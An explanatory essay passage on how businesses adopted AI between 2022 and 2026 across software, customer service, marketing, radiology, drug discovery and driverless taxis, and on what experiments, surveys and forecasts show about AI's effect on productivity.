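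By early May 2026, 39.7% of information firms, 33.9% of finance firms and about 14% of retailers used AI, according to the Census Bureau. Some of the growth in reported use comes from a change to the survey question in late 2025. Allen calculates that the change raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, which implies a rise from about 4.7% to 12.2% of manufacturers.

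Even in information, the leading sector, more than six in ten firms did not use AI in November 2025, according to Goldschlag. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds rates of AI use of 50% to 60% among the very largest firms in information, finance and professional services.

The pattern is similar in other rich countries. OECD (2026) reports that 57.3% of information and communication firms used AI in 2025, and that use grew fastest in industries that had lagged, rising in a year by 62.5% in hotels and restaurants and 59.1% in construction. Such growth rates can make small gains look large, since in an industry where 5% of firms use AI, use would grow by 60% if three more firms in every hundred adopted it.

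### What firms did with it, and why others did without

In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau asked firms that used AI what they used it for. Marketing automation was the most common use (28.4%), followed by virtual agents such as chatbots (21.6%), natural language processing (19.3%), and text analysis and data analysis (17.0% each). Only 11.4% mentioned large language models, but Bonney and colleagues suspect that many respondents were using one through their marketing software or chatbot without knowing it.

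Two years later, firms still used AI mostly for office work. Of the firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology, while production, distribution and sourcing came last. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that, among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% named writing or editing as a use, 50% searching for information and 47% analysing documents. Programming was much less common overall, but the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* puts it at 34% in the information sector and 24% in professional and technical services.

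*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the accounts of firms that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations. Writing, communication and summarising information were the most common uses, and junior employees sent many more messages than senior ones. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for these firms grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from existing customers using it more. All the researchers worked for OpenAI or under contract to it, and their data leave out people who use a personal account or a competitor's product.

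Among firms without plans to use AI in 2023–24, 81% said that it didn't apply to them, 7.3% said that they didn't know what it could do, and 6.6% worried about privacy and security. Few cited cost, although expense had been one of the next most common reasons after "not applicable" in the Census survey covering 2016 to 2018. This change fits the argument that generative AI made experiments nearly free. In North Carolina's analysis of the 2025–26 answers, "not applicable" was still the most common reason, followed by lack of knowledge.

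"Not applicable" is hard to interpret, because a firm has to know something about AI to judge whether it applies. A barber can't use a chatbot to cut hair but could use one to answer emails or write a job advertisement. Some of the 81% had probably considered AI and found no use for it, and others had never considered it.

Few firms that used AI reported that it had changed their staffing. In 2023–24, 26.6% said AI did some work that employees used to do, but nearly 85% of those said it was a small number of tasks, and 94.6% of all AI users saw no effect on employment. In the 2025–26 survey, only 10.1% said AI had replaced an employee's task, while 16.1% said it had replaced existing software or equipment. The apparent fall in task replacement may be due to the format of the later survey, which asked firms to tick items on a list.

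### The machine learning that was already at work

Banks, advertisers and manufacturers had used machine learning for years before ChatGPT appeared. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), published seven weeks before ChatGPT, reported that 72% of the 71 financial firms that replied to its survey were using or developing machine learning. The most common uses were dealing with customers (28% of applications) and managing risk (23%). Firms also used machine learning to detect fraud, price insurance and decide whom to lend to. They had moved 79% of their applications beyond the trial stage. Their biggest obstacle was old computer systems, followed by the difficulty of fitting machine learning into business processes. The sample leaned towards large firms, and firms that used machine learning may have been more likely to reply.

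When someone opens a page, an online advertising platform uses AI to predict how likely that person is to click on each available advertisement. It multiplies each probability by the advertiser's bid to choose which advertisement to show. A bid of $1.00 per click with a 2% chance of a click is worth 2 cents to the platform, while a bid of $0.60 with a 5% chance is worth 3 cents, so the lower bid wins. Nobody checks the individual predictions, because a bad one costs a fraction of a cent and the platform can measure the average error from the clicks.

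Manufacturers used cameras to find defective parts and sensor readings to predict when a machine would break down. In a Census survey covering 2017, about 12% of them used at least one of five technologies, including machine vision and self-guided vehicles, about the same share as in the information sector. The survey did not mention AI, so some firms may have counted vehicles that only follow a track. Still, manufacturing did not lag in this older kind of automation, although it later did in the use of chatbots.

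These systems each do one job and need a firm's own data and specialists to set them up, so they suit large companies. In Bonney and colleagues' figures, weighting AI-using firms by number of employees raised the share using data analysis from 17.0% to 32.9% and the share using machine learning from 13.6% to 26.2%. Chatbots are about as useful to small firms as to large ones, and the share using virtual agents barely changed, from 21.6% to 22.7%.

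Firms kept using older kinds of AI after generative tools arrived. By November 2024, 75% of British financial firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022 (the 72% above also includes firms still developing it). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 17% of their AI applications relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The other 83% were of kinds that a bank could have bought or built before 2022. Adoption therefore looks older and steadier in surveys that count all of these applications as AI than in surveys of generative AI alone.

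### Software

GitHub Copilot uses AI to suggest code, from one line to a whole function, inside the editor programmers already use. A programmer can also prompt a suggestion by writing a comment describing what the code should do, then accept it with a keystroke or ignore it and keep typing. GitHub (2022) began general sales in June 2022 at $10 a month, after more than 1.2 million programmers had tried the preview.

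According to GitHub, Copilot wrote nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where programmers had turned it on. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reports that programmers accepted only 26% of its suggestions. Both figures can be right. If an accepted suggestion averages two lines, Copilot can write 40 lines of a 100-line file with 20 accepted suggestions out of about 77 offered. Programmers were willing to reject so many suggestions because a glance was usually enough to judge one.

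A quick read of AI-written code doesn't catch every error. In 2021, researchers at New York University gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios chosen for their security risks and found weaknesses in about 40% of the programs it wrote. Programmers used tests and code reviews to find such problems long before AI, and these also work on AI-written code.

Most figures on the spread of AI rely on self-reports. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) instead estimated AI use in programming from the code itself. They had one language model describe in English Python functions that people wrote in 2018, and another write new functions from those descriptions. They then trained a classifier to tell the human versions from the AI versions and ran it on 31 million functions published on GitHub.

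In the United States, AI wrote 30% of Python functions in public GitHub projects at the end of 2024, up from about zero in 2020, with abrupt increases after the Copilot preview, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The share reached 23% to 24% in Germany and France, 22% in India and 12% in China, though many Chinese programmers publish their code elsewhere. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their functions and the most experienced programmers for 28%. The data exclude private code and other programming languages, and the classifier that identifies AI-written code makes mistakes, but this is some of the best evidence of a step change in use. The data also show that the rise began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

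In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) reported over 1 million paying GitHub Copilot users and 37,000 subscribing organisations. By January 2026 there were 4.7 million paying users, 75% more than a year earlier (Jacobs, 2026, *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*). These totals exclude users of competitors such as Anthropic's Claude Code. GitHub now sells agents that take on whole tasks, so programmers check a finished piece of work instead of each suggested line. It bills for the agents by use, which Microsoft said in October 2026 had more than doubled (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

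### Customer service

Companies had put chatbots on their websites for years before 2022. Most sorted a customer's question into one of a fixed set of topics and returned a prepared answer. A language model could write a new reply instead. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, announced Fin, a chatbot built on GPT-4, the day OpenAI launched that model. Fin searches a company's help pages, writes an answer from the relevant passages, and passes the conversation to a person if it can't find an answer. Other firms had AI draft replies for their human agents, who could edit them before sending.

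Customers usually can't tell when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. He bought the ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay, rejecting its argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The chatbot predated ChatGPT, but the ruling gave companies a reason to limit what their chatbots could promise.

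In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that a customer service assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant.

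In the winter 2025–26 Census survey, customer service was not among the three most common business functions for AI, so fewer than 41% of the firms that used AI used it to serve customers. This use may be more common among firms large enough to have a call centre.

### Images for marketing and media

The image generators of 2022 were mostly diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to millions of captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by the user's description. Designers could get four versions of an idea in about a minute, and mostly used them for mock-ups, storyboards and backgrounds. Some images were published as finished work, including covers of *The Economist* and *Cosmopolitan* in June 2022. Adobe added a generator to Photoshop in May 2023, and Microsoft said that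 by that October people had made more than 1.8 billion images with its tools.

Early image generators drew hands with too many fingers and misspelled words, but users could easily see these faults and try again for almost nothing. The legal problems were harder to see. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, in early 2023 for training on its photographs without permission. The High Court in London rejected most of Getty's case in November 2025, but that decision does not bind American courts. In February 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that the author of a comic book held copyright in its text and layout but not in the individual pictures, which Midjourney had made. An advertiser might therefore be unable to stop a rival from copying the AI-generated pictures in its campaign. To attract business customers, Adobe trained its own generator on pictures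 that it had licensed or that were out of copyright.

Publishers had more trouble with text than with images. From late 2022 the technology site CNET published 77 articles drafted by an AI system, mostly on personal finance, and later corrected 41 of them. Such errors are harder to spot than those in images, because an editor can see an extra finger at a glance but has to redo the calculation to find a mistake in compound interest.

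Marketing is now the most common business use of AI in Census Bureau data, but the Bureau doesn't separate images from text. Chatterji and colleagues found that marketing and communications staff sent more messages to ChatGPT than executives did. AI-generated images remain controversial among illustrators and photographers, whose published work was used to train many image models.

### Medical imaging

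In 2016 Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he thought it obvious that AI would soon read scans better than they did. Hospitals did buy AI software. By late 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised nearly 700 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Nearly all used older machine learning, in which a model trained on labelled scans looks for one kind of finding. One product checks scans of possible stroke patients for a blocked artery in the brain and, if it finds one, alerts a specialist, who may then see the scan sooner.

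Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, but a breast screening trial there used AI to decide which ones needed two readers. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The first results, published in August 2023, covered 80,000 women. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading in the AI group.

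AI tools for radiology have limits that accuracy scores don't show. A hospital needs separate software for strokes, broken wrists and lung nodules, and a model may do worse on scanners or patient groups unlike those in its training data. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose which scan to do, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the report.

The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. In June 2025 it employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton predicted that AI would replace them, a rise of about 5% a year, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast. Mayo may have expanded for other reasons, so its example can't show how AI affected demand for radiologists, but it does show that a hospital can adopt AI heavily without needing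 fewer of them. Hinton's claim about the software has partly come true, but he also assumed that reading scans was nearly the whole job.

### Drug discovery

In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a free database of about 350,000 protein shapes that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein scientists had catalogued. Laboratories had worked out fewer than 200,000 shapes by experiment in the previous fifty years.

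Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know the protein's shape. Finding it by experiment can take months or years, and for some proteins every attempt has failed. Researchers can look up a protein by name in the AlphaFold database and download a predicted structure. AlphaFold gives each part of the structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, which helps researchers decide how far to trust it. The laboratory considered about 35% of the predictions highly accurate and another 45% good enough for many purposes.

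Knowing a protein's shape is only an early step in developing a drug. AlphaFold 2 didn't show how a drug would attach, and it predicted a single static structure, though many proteins change shape as they work. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. Neither version predicts whether blocking a protein will help a patient. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they cause harm or don't work well enough.

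Insilico Medicine has taken an AI-designed drug further than most. It used its own software to choose a protein involved in a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule that blocks it. In June 2025 it published a trial of 71 patients, where those on the highest dose gained lung capacity and those on a placebo lost some. The trial was mainly a test of safety and was too small to settle whether the drug works. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to go from first idea to approval, so a project that began with the expanded AlphaFold database in July 2022 would normally reach pharmacies in the 2030s. The number of new drugs on sale in 2026 is therefore still a poor measure of AlphaFold's effect on research.

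### Driverless taxis

Two companies offered driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023: Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. Both used cameras, radar, laser sensors and detailed maps, and remote staff could send guidance to a car that got stuck. The city's fire department complained that the cars had got in the way of its crews dozens of times, but on 10 August state regulators voted three to one to let both companies charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour.

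On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors, its majority owner, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

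Prospect says self-driving cars have taken much longer than their makers expected because of rare events, the outliers that Marcus had warned about. If an event like a box falling off a lorry occurs once every 10,000 miles, a person driving 12,000 miles a year will encounter about one a year. A fleet that covers a million miles a week will encounter a hundred a week, but a company can't safely run such a fleet until its cars can handle most of these events.

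Waymo expanded more cautiously, opening its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities by April 2025. The service has grown since then but still covers a small part of the country. Little of this expansion came from the language models of 2022 and 2023, because Google had begun the project in 2009.

### Where use spread first

Across these six industries, AI use spread first where the work was already digital and people could easily catch mistakes. Programming and marketing images had both advantages, while taxi driving had neither. Adoption rates by sector fit the same pattern, with information at the top and construction near the bottom. But six cases are few, and several others fit the pattern badly.

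Doctors took up AI for writing notes quickly, even though mistakes in medicine are dangerous and a conversation in a consulting room isn't digital. Microsoft's software for listening to appointments and drafting the notes had covered more than 10 million of them by October 2023. In the last quarter of 2025 it handled 21 million, three times as many as a year before, for 100,000 doctors and other clinicians. That averages about 16 a week each, too few for many of them to have been using it for every patient. Adoption depends more on the task than on the industry. In this case, a microphone was enough to make the work digital, and the doctor, who was in the room, can easily check and correct the draft minutes later.

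AlphaFold's predictions are harder to check, since proving a predicted protein shape wrong can take months in a laboratory. Biologists still adopted it within a year because most proteins had no other structure available. They would have had to confirm anything important by experiment anyway, so a wrong prediction added little work. They could also use AlphaFold's confidence scores to see where to be careful.

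Finance had digital records, trained staff and long experience of machine learning, but only 6.9% of its firms reported using AI in production in early 2024. Nearly half of the British firms in the 2022 survey said regulation constrained them. Digital work and checkable answers weren't enough for wide adoption where firms also had to explain their decisions to regulators and connect new software to old systems.

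Klarna could deploy its AI customer service assistant to millions of people within a month because the company saved on wages immediately, while customers had to find the errors. Later, the company received complaints and decided to hire people again.

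## Whether AI raised the output of workers and firms

Klarna estimated that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but no matching team worked without the assistant for comparison. To measure AI's effect on output, researchers need two groups of similar workers, only one of which has the tool. It is best to choose at random who receives it, because a large difference between the groups is then unlikely to have another cause.

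### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub put Copilot on general sale, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple HTTP server, a program that sends web pages to browsers. They chose 45 of the programmers at random to use Copilot. Each program had to pass twelve automatic tests, and faster programmers earned more, from $20 up to $160. Those who completed the task took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a saving of 55.8%.

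Only 35 people in each group finished, so the true time saving could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%. The task also suited Copilot unusually well, because it was short, standard and separate from any existing software. Peng and colleagues didn't examine the quality of the code. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested how ChatGPT affected office writing in early 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience.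 On the second task, the ChatGPT group took 40% less time. Professionals from the same occupations, who didn't know which group had written what, graded its work 18% higher.

Most participants in the ChatGPT group let it do the writing, and a third of the group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who edited the answer spent about three minutes on it, and longer editing didn't lead to better grades. The tasks called for clear, general prose but not precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs. Two weeks later, a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it had no information about their company or customers.

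*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a real workplace over a longer period. It followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. An AI system built on one of OpenAI's GPT models read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages because only two people were available to train the agents. The researchers could therefore compare changes in agents' output after they got the tool with changes over the same months among agents who didn't have it yet. Managers chose the order, so it wasn't random, but they did so mainly to avoid taking a whole team off the chats at once for training.

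In 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that agents with the tool resolved nearly 14% more problems per hour, a figure they later revised to 15%. The rollout took place mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so a language model was already raising output at a large company about two years before ChatGPT's release.

A later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba partly confirms the result. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI help shortened customer service chats and raised customers' ratings, but it didn't reduce the number of customers who contacted the company again within three days. If they came back because the first answer hadn't worked, some of the work was only postponed.

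#### Consultants and the "jagged frontier"

In the fourth experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether people could tell when to trust GPT-4. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Some had GPT-4, some had GPT-4 and a short course in using it, and the rest had no AI.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from listing concepts to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

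The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without human guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Graders' score for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
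| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a short course | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI worked faster and wrote more coherent answers than those without it, but they were wrong more often. A manager who judged the work by speed and coherence would therefore have preferred the worse advice. Consultants with AI who had taken the training course did worst.

The researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would fail, so the experiment can't show how often a consultant would meet such a problem. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models might well solve this one. But as long as models fail at some tasks that look no harder than the ones they do well, workers need time to check the answers.

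### Why beginners often gained most

In all four experiments, the less experienced or less skilled workers tended to benefit most, although this pattern was statistically weak among Copilot users. Among the support agents, beginners and weaker performers resolved about 30% more problems per hour, while the best and most experienced agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

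The support tool was trained on past chats, and its developer had marked which ones came from the company's best agents. It passed on good agents' habits that are hard to describe in a manual but appear across thousands of transcripts, such as asking several questions before diagnosing a problem. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents had less to gain because the suggestions were based on how they already worked.

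Some of the improvement came from agents learning. During outages, when the software offered no suggestions, agents who had been using it still resolved more problems than they had before they got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a possible long-term drawback: the best agents followed the suggestions more and more closely, which could leave future versions of the tool with fewer original solutions to learn from.

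Weak writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment caught up because nearly everyone given ChatGPT handed in text it had written. People with low grades on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale and saved about ten minutes. Strong writers saved the same amount of time, but their grades did not change. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. ChatGPT narrowed the gap in the quality of participants' work, but there is no sign that it made anyone a better writer.

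Beginners don't always gain the most, though. The published version of Daniotti and colleagues' study of code on GitHub found that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. It found that all of the gain went to experienced programmers, although beginners used AI more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which AI advice helped the stronger ones and harmed the weaker ones.

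In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues review the experiments and conclude that beginners tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. This may be because complex work depends more on judging the model's answer. For example, a new support agent can safely send a standard reply, but a new programmer may not notice that a suggested function will break another part of the project.

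### Smaller gains in ordinary work

The same review found productivity gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in field experiments, which take place in real workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Natural experiments, in which researchers compare people who happened to get a tool at different times, generally found even smaller gains.

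The most detailed evidence on ordinary work comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose eleven occupations in which chatbots could clearly save time, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. Chatbot users estimated that they saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

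Statistics Denmark matched each answer to official records of the person's pay and hours. Since ChatGPT's release, users' pay and hours had changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and by June 2024 the researchers could rule out an average effect above 1%. A revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), uses records through December 2024 and rules out effects above 2%.

Pay is an imperfect guide to output, however. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. For a time saving of 2.8%, that means a pay rise of at most 0.2%, which the records are too imprecise to show. The study is strong evidence that AI hadn't yet changed wages, but its only evidence on output is the workers' own estimates.

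The Danish figure is consistent with the experiments. If ChatGPT cuts the time a writing task takes by 40%, as Noy and Zhang found, a worker who uses it on 7% of the week's work, or less than three hours, will save 2.8% of the week. The experiments measured how much time AI saved on a suitable task, but the Danish workers spent most of their time on other work.

Employers also seemed to make a difference. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbot and trained people to use it, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But encouragement wasn't randomly assigned, so some of these employers may have had more work that suited a chatbot. In the 2026 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard compare the lack of visible results so far to the dip in the productivity J-curve.

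#### What happened to the saved time

Korean workers reported similar savings. In the 2025 survey by Suh and Oh, people who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8%. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the cut was 1.4%. The largest savings were in data analysis and preparing teaching materials, while handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer.

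The survey also asked users to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. Those who had saved more time did not tend to report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time to make their day easier. An employee on a fixed salary who finishes a report an hour early has little reason to ask for another one, whereas the freelancers in the Copilot experiment earned more for finishing quickly.

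This conclusion is plausible but not secure. People can only guess at how much their output has changed, and random errors in those guesses push a correlation towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and two-fifths of those attributed this to unfamiliarity with AI. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. In both surveys, saving time rarely led to shorter official hours, but the findings differ on whether employers got more work in return.

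In the Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey, firms that had adopted AI between 2020 and 2022 most often said that their number of workers had stayed the same. Firms that reported a change were more likely to report an increase than a cut. The most common reason for adopting AI was to make the firm's processes better or more reliable, whereas about half of the firms that bought robots wanted to automate work that people did. The survey shows that AI rarely led to staff cuts in the years before generative AI spread. It does not show how AI affected output, because a firm that produced 5% more with the same staff would also have answered "no change".

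### Programmers from 2025 onwards

Surveys like these depend on people knowing how much time they save, and a trial by METR gives good reason to doubt that they do. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but believed it had made them 20% faster, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The programmers in the Copilot experiment instead underestimated their gain, guessing 35% when the measured gain was 55.8%.

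The Copilot trial tested AI under more favourable conditions than METR's did. METR's programmers worked on large projects they already knew well, so they had less to gain from suggestions, and the suggestions had more existing code to conflict with. METR's trial also had only 16 participants, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but the margins of error for both groups included no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had refused to take part or had withheld some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI.

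Companies can count what their programmers produce, and some set targets for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a long-term study of a company that ordered a doubling of output. As its title suggests, one difficulty with such an order is that people still have to check what AI writes. The counts can also mislead. A developer can meet a target by splitting one code change into two, so twice as many changes may not mean twice as much useful software.

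Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of the AI tools they used, and compared adopters with similar developers. They measured coding activity mainly by commits, the sets of changes that a programmer saves to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work under a programmer's direction brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

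These effects are much larger than Daniotti and colleagues' 3.6%, partly because they include tools that barely existed in 2024. Some developers may also have adopted a new tool just as they started a busy project, which would make its effect look bigger, and comparing them with similar developers can't fully correct for this. But the rise from 40% to 180% is hard to explain without large improvements in the tools, and most of that rise came after the systems of 2022 and 2023.

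The gains were much smaller at the end of the process. According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to 50% more projects but only 30% more software releases.

### Why a faster stage may hardly speed up the job

Suppose a team takes 40 hours to add a feature to its software and spends a fifth of that time writing code. The table shows what happens if AI halves the writing time or cuts it to zero.

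| Stage | Without AI | Writing takes half as long | Writing takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Writing the code | 8 hours | 4 hours | 0 hours |
| Testing and fixing it | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Review and release | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| **Total** | **40 hours** | **36 hours** | **32 hours** |
| **Gain in features per hour of work** | – | **11%** | **25%** |

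Suppose writing code takes up 20% of a programming job and AI halves the time it takes. An experiment on that stage alone would correctly report that programmers work twice as fast, but the team would produce only 11% more features. In general, if a stage takes up a share p of the job and AI cuts its time by a fraction r, output per hour rises by 1 ÷ (1 − p × r) − 1. Even if AI cut the time spent writing code to zero, the gain couldn't pass 25% unless AI also sped up other stages.

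The example assumes that the other stages take no longer than before, but a large increase in new code can slow them down. Suppose a team used to write 50 changes a week and its reviewers can check 65. If AI raises the number of changes by 180%, to 140, the reviewers can still check only 65. That is 30% more than the 50 they checked before, and another 75 changes join the queue each week. The team can clear the queue only by hiring more reviewers, checking less carefully or letting AI do some of the checking.

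Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between coding and releases in a similar way, as a chain whose human links limit the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and values well below 1 mean that each is of little use without more of the other. A common formula in economics shows what 0.25 implies:

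output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI's contribution and H is human effort, both starting at 1, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited AI would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative assumptions, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

An elasticity estimated from past data reflects the tools and working habits of that time. If agents learn to test and review code reliably, less of the chain will depend on people and the limit will rise.

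More releases also don't necessarily mean that users benefit more. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps on four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. If the extra apps mostly compete for the same users' time, even the 30% overstates how much AI coding tools have benefited users.

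## What productivity, growth and interest rates showed

If AI were transforming a whole economy, the change would eventually appear in national statistics. The most direct measure is labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Growth in total output is a less precise measure because output also rises when more people work. Interest rates depend partly on people's expectations, so they could change years before productivity does.

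These measures miss some benefits. National accounts value most things at the price buyers pay, so a student's free conversation with ChatGPT adds almost nothing to them. But a change on the scale that Karnofsky meant by "transformative" would be impossible to miss. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff needs growth of about 19% a year, while the output of American businesses outside farming grew by about 2.6% in 2025.

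### Two forecasts and the arithmetic behind them

On 26 March 2023, twelve days after GPT-4's release, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs published one of the most widely quoted forecasts. Like Eloundou and colleagues, they started from the O\*NET database. They judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale, and they excluded jobs that people do mostly outdoors or with their hands. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of work in the US and 18% worldwide. The US share was 46% in office administration, 44% in law and 6% in construction.

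Goldman Sachs concluded in 2023 that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, and raise the world's annual output by 7%. In the full report, the ten years begin only after "widespread adoption" and the 7% arrives "eventually". People often take it to mean 7% by 2033, a reading invited by the bank's own summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*. In a separate Goldman Sachs forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, AI has no measurable effect before that year and adds only 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034.

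An extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year for a decade, as Goldman forecast, would leave output per hour about 16% higher. An economy would get the same gain by saving 14% of its working hours and using all of them productively, so the forecast requires AI to save a little over half of the quarter of working hours it could in principle take over. American productivity grew by 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg News' *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*, so the extra growth would more than double the pace.

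Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, made a far smaller forecast that April. It was for total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. If a bakery buys a second oven and sells 20% more bread per hour of work, its labour productivity rises by 20%, but its total factor productivity rises only by the part of the increase that the oven doesn't explain.

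Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that the gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He filled in the numbers like this:

1. AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. This came from the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Automating them would pay within ten years in 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
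3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, the average of the 40% in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% among customer support agents.
4. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of those tasks, so the total cost falls by 15.4%.
5. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71%.

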